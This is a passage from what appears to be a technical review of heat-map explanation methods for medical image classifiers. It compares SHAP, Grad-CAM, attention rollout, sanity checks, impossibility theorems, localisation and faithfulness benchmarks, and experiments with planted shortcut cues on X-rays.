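The sum covers every set J of features that does not include j, where |J| is the size of the set and n is the total number of features. v(J) is the model's average score when the features in J keep their values from the patient's image and the others take values from a reference, such as other patients' images. The formula is equivalent to revealing the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in score when j is revealed. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has far too many orders to calculate, so the software hides groups of pixels and estimates the average.

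SHAP is also complete, but more than one way of dividing the credit among inputs satisfies completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give the first input all the credit, while SHAP's rule gives each input half. They call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". Two maps can therefore disagree even when both methods work as designed.

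### Last-layer attention and attention rollout

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It adds one more token, named CLS, which has no patch of its own and gathers information from the others. In every layer, each token takes in a weighted mixture of all the tokens, with the weights

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d).

Q holds a "query" and K a "key" for each token, both calculated from the token with learned parameters. The length of each query and key is d. The product QKᵀ measures how well each query matches each key (the T means that K's rows and columns are swapped). Softmax then converts each row into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses these weights to mix a third set of numbers, the values V. Several units, called heads, do this in parallel. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the CLS token.

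A last-layer attention map shows the CLS row of A in the final layer, usually averaged over the heads. By then the tokens have exchanged information many times, so a high weight on one token does not mean that the information came from that patch. Attention rollout tries to trace it back through the layers, as Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, explain. For each layer, it averages the heads and adds the identity matrix I, because each token also keeps its old content. It then multiplies the matrices of all L layers:

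Â^(l) = I + (1/H) Σ_h A_h^(l),

R = Â^(L) × … × Â^(2) × Â^(1).

A_h^(l) is the attention matrix of head h in layer l, and H is the number of heads. The CLS row of R is the map. Many implementations also rescale each row to sum to 1.

Neither attention formula includes the diagnosis, so a transformer that scores 14 conditions has the same rollout map for pneumonia as for an enlarged heart, given the same image. A radiologist may be convinced by a map that highlights the heart beside the words "enlarged heart", even though the same map would appear beside "pneumonia". Some newer methods, including one by Ayyar and colleagues, make the map specific to a diagnosis by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of that diagnosis's score.

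Attention maps also leave out the values V and the processing that follows each mixing step. Ayyar and colleagues summarise the debate over whether attention explains a model. Critics found that shuffling the attention weights often did not change the predictions, while defenders argue that attention can be one explanation of a model's behaviour, even if it is not the complete one. The critics' result matters more for finding shortcuts, because if shuffling the weights leaves the output unchanged, a high weight is poor evidence that the model relies on a region.

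The table compares the methods and gives the result of each for the brightness model. These results hold if the baseline and the hidden regions are black, Grad-CAM's only feature map is the image itself, and the transformer gives each of the four patches equal attention.

| Method | What the number for a region measures | Specific to one diagnosis? | Map of the brightness model |
|---|---|---|---|
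| Input gradient | Effect of a tiny change | Yes | Uniform |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the difference from the baseline score | Yes | Dimmed copy of the image |
| Grad-CAM | Presence of patterns that raise the score | Yes | Dimmed copy |
| LIME | Effect of hiding the region, in a simplified model | Yes | Dimmed copy |
| SHAP | Average effect of revealing the region | Yes | Dimmed copy |
| Last-layer attention | Weight of the patch's token in the final layer | No | Uniform |
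| Attention rollout | Estimated weight over all layers | No | Uniform |

A uniform map is less misleading here than a dimmed copy, because the model does use the whole image.

### Do the maps depend on the model?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested a minimal requirement, that an explanation of a model should change when the model does. One test replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back until nothing learned remained. The other trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. The images were everyday photographs, handwritten digits and items of clothing.

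Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that produces crisp maps by discarding negative values at each ReLU on the way back to the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that result by a Grad-CAM map. The maps from both guided methods stayed almost the same even when every parameter was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines in an image without a trained model.

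With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost immediately. The outline remained for the reason shown in the brightness example: with a black baseline, the method multiplies gradients by the image, so the image appears in the map regardless of what the model has learned. Someone looking at a map that shows only the size of each value, not its sign, could mistake a random network's map for a real explanation.

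*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* calls this a landmark study and reports that several widely used methods gave similar maps after randomisation. That is accurate, but the finding does not apply to Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods in radiology, which passed the randomisation test.

Later work disputed both the failures and the passes. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images could explain some failures. If a picture contains only a digit, an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, as a trained one does, so correct maps of both networks would highlight it. They therefore built tasks in which only part of the image mattered. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the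 espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one.

This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. But it gives little reason to trust the method on chest X-rays, which resemble the original tasks more than the new ones because one body fills the frame in a standard position. A map that mostly traces the body's outlines would look plausible whether or not the network had learned anything.

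Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a map of random noise does very well on the randomisation test, because two noise maps never resemble each other. They also pointed out that randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, the whole network ignores it before and after randomisation, so a faithful map should be blank there both times. When they covered parts of images and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did better than input gradients and integrated gradients, although it had ranked below both in the randomisation test.

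The point about lower layers applies to partly randomised networks, so it does not explain why guided backpropagation hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the whole network. Yona and Greenfeld's objection might explain that. Binder and colleagues accept that a good map should depend on the model, but they reject using the test to rank methods.

Researchers still use the test on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of transformer and found that the maps changed greatly after randomisation. The paper treats this as evidence that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. That conclusion is too strong, because maps of random noise would also pass the test.

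### The impossibility theorems

A method's output can depend on the model and still be a poor guide to whether the model relies on a particular cue. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied whether a feature's value in a map shows how the model's output would change if someone altered that feature. One of their examples is whether a model uses a watermark on an X-ray.

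The main theorem in "Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone. For these methods, no rule for interpreting the map is guaranteed to do better than guessing. In the worst case, the sensitivity and specificity of a rule such as "a high value means the model is sensitive to this pixel" add up to at most 1, which flipping a coin also achieves.

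A map that satisfies completeness depends on the model's behaviour far from the patient's image, although the question is how the model behaves near it. Suppose a model takes a single pixel, with brightness 1 in the image and 0 in the baseline. Completeness requires the pixel's value in the map to equal S(1) − S(0), where S is the model's score, whatever happens in between. If the score rises from 0 to 1 while the pixel is still dark and then stays flat, the map gives the pixel a value of 1, although small changes to the actual image don't affect the score. If the score is the same at 0 and 1 but is rising steeply at 1, the map gives the pixel a value of 0, although small changes to the image affect the score a lot.

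The theorem holds under two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes in question. Second, the set of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the image with a function made of straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

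The theorem shows that a map alone cannot rule out a model that behaves in the opposite way. A given map may still be correct, but any confidence in it has to come from further knowledge about the model. The theorem does not settle what a map reveals about a change that takes a feature all the way to its baseline value, such as blacking out a whole side marker.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether networks trained on real data behave better than the worst case. They used ten networks for each of three collections of small images, showing digits, clothing and everyday objects. They changed individual pixels by up to 10% of their range and compared the effect on the output with the map. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing, and so did input gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. Single pixels are a harsh test, though, because a radiologist looks at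 regions and a text tag covers many pixels.

If the model is linear, the usual explanation methods recover its behaviour exactly. Input gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input. For larger changes, a developer can alter the feature many times and observe the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a watermark of ten pixels, about 20,000 runs of the model would detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. They count the model as sensitive if changing the pixels by 5% shifts the output by more than 1%, and they assume a limit on how abruptly the output can change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and the developer must already suspect the watermark to test for it.

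In a version of their paper dated November 2026, Günther and colleagues extended the negative results. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model might predict for other cases. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Both become informative when the model is known to be simple, for example because its output cannot change sharply. This is consistent with the positive result for gradients, which concerned only tiny changes to one image. Günther and colleagues proved their theorems for tabular data and left the consequences for images to future work.

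### What "missing" means in a scan

Integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all need a way to represent the absence of a feature. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that the model scores near zero and that contains no signal. They consider a black image suitable for photographs of objects. They note that random noise would also qualify, but that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. For the brightness model, the choice of baseline determines which pixels stand out.

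| Baseline | Pixel 1 (0.9) | Pixel 2 (0.7) | Pixel 3 (0.2) | Pixel 4 (0.2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.075 | −0.075 | 0 |
| White (1) | −0.025 | −0.075 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

Each row uses the same model and image but a different baseline. The bone has the largest values when the baseline is black. When it is white, all the values are negative, and those in the lung are largest in magnitude.

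Black areas in a medical scan are often signs of disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of manometry, which records pressure in the gullet as an image. Low values can mean that the muscle has stopped contracting, which is the disease itself. With a black baseline, x_i − x′_i is close to zero in those areas, so integrated gradients give them almost no weight. A pneumothorax can cause similar trouble, because it can appear on an X-ray as a missing lung boundary or contrast.

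Hiding regions with black patches can also distort the model's output. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a transformer correctly classified as "tumor". Blacking out patches away from the tumour changed the classification to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. LIME or SHAP would count those patches as evidence for the tumour, so the model would appear to rely on a shortcut in the background. But the classification may have changed only because the model was not trained on images with black squares.

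They measure this missingness bias by how often the model gives each answer:

bias = D_KL(answers on masked images ‖ answers on intact images).

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of answers have the same proportions and grows as the proportions differ more. The MCal correction leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its output scores with a linear formula, fitted so that predictions on masked images match those on the intact originals. It takes little computation and improved LIME and SHAP maps on brain scans by the paper's own measure. However, the maps then explain the model together with its correction, and a hospital would use the model without it.

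Geiger and colleagues instead replace the black baseline with a healthy version of the same patient's scan, made by a generative model. They require a baseline to have a neutral disease score, look like a plausible scan and stay close to the original. On three kinds of medical image, this moved the maps towards the regions that experts had outlined. On chest X-rays, however, 85% of the map's total weight still fell outside those regions, compared with 92% with the black baseline.

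A healthy baseline can hide the shortcuts a developer is looking for. If the generative model removes the pneumothorax but leaves the chest drain, then x_i − x′_i is zero at the drain, and integrated gradients give the drain no weight however much the classifier relies on it. The map would look cleaner because it omitted the shortcut. A developer could still detect the problem by checking the classifier's score for the healthy version, which would remain high if the classifier were responding to the drain.

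## Benchmarks of heat maps against experts and against the model

Using healthy baselines can hide a shortcut and so bring a heat map closer to an expert's outline. Agreement with experts therefore does not show that a map describes the model, so researchers benchmark heat maps in two ways. Localisation tests compare the map with an expert's outline of the disease. Faithfulness tests hide the regions the map highlights and measure how the model's output changes.

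### Why the two kinds of test can disagree

The simplest localisation test is the pointing game. A map scores a hit if its highest value lies inside the expert's outline, and the hit rate is the share of findings with a hit. Intersection over union (IoU) is stricter. It takes the region formed by the map's highest values and divides the area where this region overlaps the outline by the total area the two cover. Some studies also report the share of the map's heat that falls inside the outline.

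The usual faithfulness tests are deletion and insertion. In the deletion test, researchers hide parts of the image one by one, starting with the one the map ranks highest, and record the model's score at each step. If the map ranks the parts correctly, the score falls early and the area under the score curve is small. The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the parts in the same order, so a large area is better.

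Suppose a pneumothorax model adds 0.8 to its score for a visible chest drain and 0.2 for visible air around the lung. One of the X-ray's four equal regions contains the drain, another contains the air, and the other two don't affect the score. A radiologist outlines the air. If hiding a region removes only that region's contribution, two possible maps score as follows.

| Map's ranking of the regions | Hit in the pointing game? | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
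|---|---|---|---|
| Drain, air, the other two | No | 0.175 | 0.825 |
| Air, drain, the other two | Yes | 0.325 | 0.675 |

The map that ranks the drain first is correct, and it fails the pointing game for that reason. A low localisation score can therefore warn a developer that the model is biased, but a poor map of an unbiased model would also score low, so the score alone cannot show whether the model or the map is at fault. A high score does not rule out bias, because a map can match the expert's outline perfectly even if the patient's age has changed the model's output.

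### Early comparisons with radiologists

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on networks that detected pneumothorax or pneumonia. They treated each map as a pixel-by-pixel detector of disease and calculated the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 if the map ranks every outlined pixel above all the others. For comparison, they trained separate networks on the experts' outlines or boxes. They also averaged all the outlines from the training and validation images into one mask, which they used for every patient without any model.

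| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Eight heat-map methods | 0.024–0.224 | 0.160–0.519 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI located disease significantly better than the average mask, which is a guess based on where disease usually occurs. XRAI builds on integrated gradients and scores whole regions instead of pixels.

XRAI also failed the randomisation test on both datasets. Its maps from a fully randomised network resembled its maps from the trained network more than its maps for two random patients resembled each other. The method that agreed best with the experts was therefore one of those that depended too little on the model. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test but had failed when Adebayo and colleagues used everyday photographs, so whether a method passes can depend on the images and the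 pass mark.

Arun and colleagues also compared heat maps from pairs of networks with the same design and training data. Most methods gave quite different maps for the two pneumothorax networks. Arun and colleagues count this against the methods, but the networks may have learned different cues, in which case faithful maps should differ.

Saporta and colleagues (2022) added a human benchmark. They compared seven heat-map methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, on ten findings in chest X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others marked the same findings independently, which showed how closely experts agree. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reported that the heat maps consistently did worse than the radiologists.

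Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average its IoU was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its IoU was 76% lower and its hit rate 66% lower. Maps did worst on small or irregularly shaped findings, as expected from a method that stretches a 14 × 14 grid over a large X-ray. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists for two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). The researchers published 643 of the reference outlines as a dataset called CheXlocalize.

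Heat maps from newer networks still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used 520 findings for which radiologists had also marked the most representative point. The radiologists' points fell inside the reference outline 89% of the time. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside it for 58% of findings with a convolutional network and 38% with a vision transformer.

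### Transformers and the choice of test

*Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of heat map for vision transformers, judging them only by localisation. The maps were last-layer attention, Grad-CAM, and the Chefer method, which traces relevance from the diagnosis back through every layer. The four datasets covered bowel polyps, breast tumours on MRI, inflammation of the gullet, and bone X-rays with fractures or implants. Medical experts drew boxes around the abnormality in 50 images from each dataset. The researchers trained four transformers per dataset, one from scratch and three pretrained on everyday photographs in different ways.

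Attention had a higher hit rate than Grad-CAM in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and network, while the Chefer method usually had the highest IoU. On breast MRI, all three methods did poorly, with an average IoU of at most 0.08.

Accuracy was a poor guide to these scores. Two of the polyp networks classified more than 99% of images correctly, but the peak of the attention map fell inside the expert's box in 36% of images for one and 96% for the other. For the gullet images, a network with 69% accuracy had a hit rate of 98%. Chung and colleagues point out that the boxes in that dataset were large, so an imprecise map could easily score a hit. They also warn that spurious correlations can make comparisons with expert annotations misleading.

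Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, used deletion and insertion instead. They compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout, which weights each layer's attention by the gradient for the diagnosis. They applied both to four transformers that classified blood cells or breast ultrasound images. Grad-CAM did better in six of eight comparisons on insertion but only four of eight on deletion, although they conclude that it was consistently better. Its advantage was clearest for DINO, a transformer whose initial training used no labels, where it did better on both tests and both datasets.

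Barekatain and Glocker suggest that developers consider the quality of a model's explanations, as well as its accuracy, when choosing between models. Deletion and insertion scores are risky for this purpose because they can favour a shortcut. In the pneumothorax example, a model that relied only on the drain would have a deletion area of 0.125 with a correct map. This is better than the 0.175 of the model that also uses the air, because hiding the drain would be enough to bring the drain-only model's output to zero.

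The result of a deletion test also depends on how researchers hide a region. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven methods on 116 breast MRI scans, using a transformer that classified each scan as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. To hide a patch, they painted it black or white, gave it the lowest brightness in the image, or used attention masking, which removes the patch from the transformer's calculations without repainting it. The table gives the deletion area for four of the methods and for a random ranking.

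| Ranking of patches | Black | Lowest brightness | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the random ranking did about as well as the real methods and slightly better than HiResCAM. This is probably due to missingness bias, since black squares can disturb the model's output wherever they appear. Attention masking clearly separated all the methods in the table from the random ranking, which shows that black patches can make a useful map look no better than noise. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout swapped places depending on how the researchers hid the patches, but their margins of error overlap, so the swap means little.

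Poolpol and colleagues also examined whether the comparison with plain attention is fair, since an attention map is the same for every diagnosis. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three diagnoses, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than last-layer attention's 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore seems to come from being specific to one diagnosis. The classifier was right for only 57% of the scans, and the ranking might differ for a more accurate one.

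Chung and colleagues' results favour attention over Grad-CAM, while the class-specific results of Poolpol and colleagues favour Grad-CAM. The studies used different models and images, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but a developer could find support for either method. Broader comparisons have not settled which method is better. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested 11 methods on everyday photographs and ten medical datasets. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, ranked first overall for a convolutional network but near the bottom for a vision transformer. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026), the deletion test likewise ranked three methods differently for different networks.

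### Attention in medical vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question, then answers in words. Developers can display its attention as a heat map beside the answer. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested whether these maps show which parts of a chest X-ray affect the answer.

They tested three versions of the medical model MedGemma-4B: the base model, one fine-tuned in five layers, and one fine-tuned in all 34. They also tested LLaVA-RAD and CheXagent, which specialise in chest X-rays, and Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model. Two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM maps served as controls. Each question was whether a particular finding was present.

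One test used 637 cases from PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays in which radiologists drew boxes around findings. The researchers measured how much the areas the model attended to most overlapped with the correct box, then repeated the measurement with boxes they had shifted, moved far away or resized at random. For base MedGemma, the overlap was 0.037 with the correct box and between 0.042 and 0.052 with the altered ones. Its attention was therefore slightly less likely to fall on the finding than on other parts of the X-ray.

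A second test used the 643 outlines in CheXlocalize. The researchers applied four methods to MedGemma but only raw attention to LLaVA-RAD and Qwen3-VL. No method placed more than 22% of its heat inside the radiologists' outlines. Fine-tuning all of MedGemma's layers raised the hit rate of raw attention from 7% to 43%, but almost four-fifths of the heat still lay outside the outlines.

The third test measured faithfulness. The researchers divided each PadChest image into a grid, usually of 16 × 16 patches, and greyed out one patch at a time. For each patch they calculated

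δ = m(original image) − m(image with the patch hidden),

where m is the margin by which the model favours its answer. A large δ means that the patch supported the answer. They then calculated the rank correlation between δ and attention, which would be 1 if both ranked the patches in the same order and 0 if the rankings were unrelated.

| Model | Correlation between attention and δ |
|---|---|
| MedGemma, base | −0.098 |
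| MedGemma, five layers fine-tuned | −0.050 |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 |

The negative values are statistically clear but so small that a patch's attention barely helps predict whether the patch supported the answer. When the researchers counted changes in either direction, the correlation for base MedGemma was −0.263. Integrated gradients did no better, at −0.276, so the problem extends beyond attention.

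LLaVA-RAD's positive value is not reassuring, because the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Hiding patches therefore changed very little. Answering from the question alone is a severe shortcut, but the model's attention map still highlights parts of the X-ray as if they had affected the answer.

Sadanandan and Behzadan report that the two classifiers passed the tests that the vision-language models failed, but the difference was smaller than this suggests. The classifiers passed the localisation test because their maps matched the outlines better than shuffled maps did. One of them, a DenseNet, still placed only 20.9% of its heat inside the outlines, about the same as the best MedGemma map. Its hit rate was 12.5 percentage points above that of shuffled maps, compared with 12.0 for one of MedGemma's attention maps. The paper gives no correlation with δ for either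 classifier. It reports an insertion test for the DenseNet, with an area of 0.690 compared with 0.666 for a random order, which is a real but small effect. The classifiers' maps therefore contained some information about where the disease was, but the evidence that they were faithful is weak.

The negative correlation also depends on the dataset. On 300 questions about VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, the three MedGemma versions had correlations between +0.053 and +0.061. More generally, attention was nearly unrelated to δ on both datasets. One weakness of hiding one patch at a time is that the answer may not change if neighbouring patches contain the same evidence. All the vision-language models were small, with three to eight billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

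A poor attention map does not prove that a model relied on the wrong region. CheXagent's attention was not available, so the researchers used a test that needs no heat map. They covered the region a radiologist had boxed and compared the effect with that of covering a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, covering the boxed region had a much larger effect, so the model relied on the right region. On PadChest, there was no clear difference.

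### Using the scores to look for bias

A low localisation score can be hard to interpret. Earlier research on a dataset of 3,064 brain MRI images found that tumour type could be predicted from information outside the tumour, such as the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network on these images. It recognised about 95% of pituitary tumours, but Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the tumour in only 7% of those images. A correct map of a biased model would look like this, but so would a coarse map that missed a small tumour, and Akter and colleagues do not claim to know which it was.

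They then trained a second network with a penalty that encouraged Grad-CAM maps to change in the same way as the image when they cropped or flipped it. Over all tumour types, the hit rate rose from 27% to 36%. In the faithfulness tests, insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third test did not change. These mixed results do not support the conclusion that the network had begun to rely more on the tumour.

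Plausible maps also do not indicate which diagnoses are correct. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, using images from the training hospital and from hospitals in California and Hanoi. At the training hospital, this measure separated correct from false positive findings about as well as guessing, with an AUC for Grad-CAM of 0.48 on the convolutional network and 0.52 on the transformer. The distance between the model's score and its decision threshold did better, with AUCs of 0.65 and 0.66. For the convolutional network, findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the training hospital but more often right in Hanoi, so a warning rule based on the training hospital's maps would have misled doctors in Hanoi. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, found that maps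 for wrong diagnoses often highlighted regions that were abnormal, which would make the errors look convincing.

Faithfulness tests are better suited to finding shortcuts because they do not assume that the model uses signs of the disease. But they work best when the cue is in one place. If a model relied on signs of which hospital took the X-ray, hiding the highest-ranked regions would hardly affect it, because most other parts of the image can also reveal the hospital, as Zech and colleagues found. The model's score would fall only near the end of the deletion test, so a correct map and a random one would get similar results. The same applies to traces of race.

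Most localisation benchmarks also lack outlines of the objects that might serve as shortcuts. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that much of a chest tube may lie outside the expert's outline of a pneumothorax, and that signs of a portable X-ray are not outlined at all. Saporta and colleagues' study is a partial exception because its ten findings included "support devices", such as chest tubes, catheters and pacemakers. The networks detected these devices with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's peak fell on a device in only 36% of the images. The networks may have inferred the devices from other signs of serious illness, or the coarse maps may have missed thin tubes. Either way, the brightest spot on the map could not reliably show whether a network was using a chest tube as a shortcut.

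## Experiments with planted shortcuts

When a heat map does not highlight a chest tube, it is hard to know whether the map is wrong or the network was not using the tube. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut. They add an artificial cue, such as a text tag, to the training images of one class, train a model, confirm that it relies on the cue, and check whether an explanation method shows this. Because the researchers already know that the model relies on the cue, these experiments provide the most direct evidence on whether explanations can reveal shortcuts.

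### Planting a cue and confirming reliance

In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2020), Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on tissue slides. They cut the slides into patches of 200 × 200 pixels and recoloured a 5 × 5 pixel square in the top left corner of every cancer patch. The square was small and close in colour to the stain, so it was hard to see in some patches. A network trained on these patches reached 100% accuracy in testing.

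The researchers then used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a heat-map method that passes the model's score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. The maps highlighted the corner instead of the cells. Hägele and colleagues concluded that a map of a single affected patch is enough to expose such a shortcut. But the conditions made the shortcut easier to detect, because the mark was always in the same place and appeared in every cancer patch, and the people reading the maps knew about it.

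High accuracy suggests that a model uses the planted cue but does not prove it. Changing the cue is a better check. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* describes a test using dog photographs with geometrical shapes in the background. An ordinary classifier had an F1 score of 0.926 when each shape appeared with the same class as in training, and 0.419 when the researchers removed the shapes. They also tested it on images where the shapes were paired with the wrong classes.

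Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned this kind of check into a number, the spurious score:

score = P(model predicts the marked class once the cue is added | it predicted another class before).

If a model assigns 100 unmarked images to other classes, and adding the cue moves 90 of them into the marked class, its score is 0.9. The researchers called a model "spurious" if its score was above 0.85, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every class and every cue in the study. A model that relies moderately on a cue, as many real models probably do, belongs to neither group.

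### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on 12,282 hand X-rays to assign a child to one of five stages of growth, and on 5,778 knee X-rays to grade arthritis on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale. They also included a dog-breed task. They planted one of three cues at a time: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They added the tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

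They tested four heat-map methods and compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two pictures look and equals 1 if they are identical. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They used three measures, one of which has two versions.

| Measure | First map | Second map | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
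| Known signal | Spurious model, marked image | Ideal map that highlights only the cue | High |
| Cause for concern | Spurious model, unmarked image | Normal model, same image | Low |
| False alarm | Normal model, marked image | Spurious model, same image | Low |
| False alarm against the ideal map | Normal model, marked image | Ideal map that highlights only the cue | Low |

The known-signal measure applies when a developer already suspects the cue and looks at images that contain it. The cause-for-concern measure applies when a developer knows nothing about the cue and sees only ordinary images. If the spurious model's maps of those images look like a normal model's, they give the developer no warning. The false-alarm measures show whether a map highlights a cue that the model ignores.

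The results below are for hand and knee X-rays, in that order.

| Method | Known tag | Known blur | Cause for concern (tag) | False alarm against the ideal map (tag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 / 0.51 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.37 / 0.32 | 0.56 / 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.49 | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.39 / 0.33 | 0.53 / 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.47 | 0.19 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.46 / 0.41 |
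| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.13 / 0.31 | 0.75 / 0.66 | 0.61 / 0.63 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the image contained it and the model relied on it. The results for the stripes were similar. The maps did not show the blur, even though the researchers had confirmed that the models relied on it. Adebayo and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues (2021), who also found heat maps ineffective for cues that are not visible. However, the evidence on blur is less consistent than the table suggests. Another table in the paper's appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays. The paper's conclusion matches the low values.

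The false alarms are a more serious problem for anyone using the maps. The normal models ignored the tag, but their maps of tagged images still resembled the ideal map for a model that relies only on the tag. For SmoothGrad on knee X-rays, the similarity was 0.48 for normal models and 0.49 for spurious ones, so the maps hardly distinguished the two. Part of this similarity may come from the measure, because the ideal map is blank outside the tag and will score as similar to any map that is also mostly blank. That would not explain why the values for normal and spurious models are so close. A developer who sees a highlighted tag therefore cannot conclude that the model relies on it.

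The results for unknown cues are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal a cue that the developer does not know about. But for three of the four methods, the spurious and normal models' maps of ordinary X-rays were only weakly similar by the study's own scale, with cause-for-concern values between 0.32 and 0.39. This difference may not come from the tag, since Arun and colleagues found that two networks with the same design and training data can produce quite different maps. Comparing pairs of normal models would have shown how much difference to expect, but the measure does not include this comparison.

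A developer would also have no unbiased model for comparison, as with the photoacoustic devices. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the developer has to choose the right images and the right class. To see the tag in the hand X-ray maps, someone must map what supported the pre-puberty score in a tagged image. A developer who doesn't already suspect the tag is unlikely to do this, although a tag that appears in many images might turn up by chance. The researchers also tested the explanations on 200 participants.

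### Concepts and influential training images

The study also included two kinds of explanation that are not heat maps. One of them, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept, which the developer defines by collecting example images. A linear classifier learns to separate the network's internal values for these examples from those for other images. This gives a direction in the internal values that represents the concept, and TCAV calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the class score.

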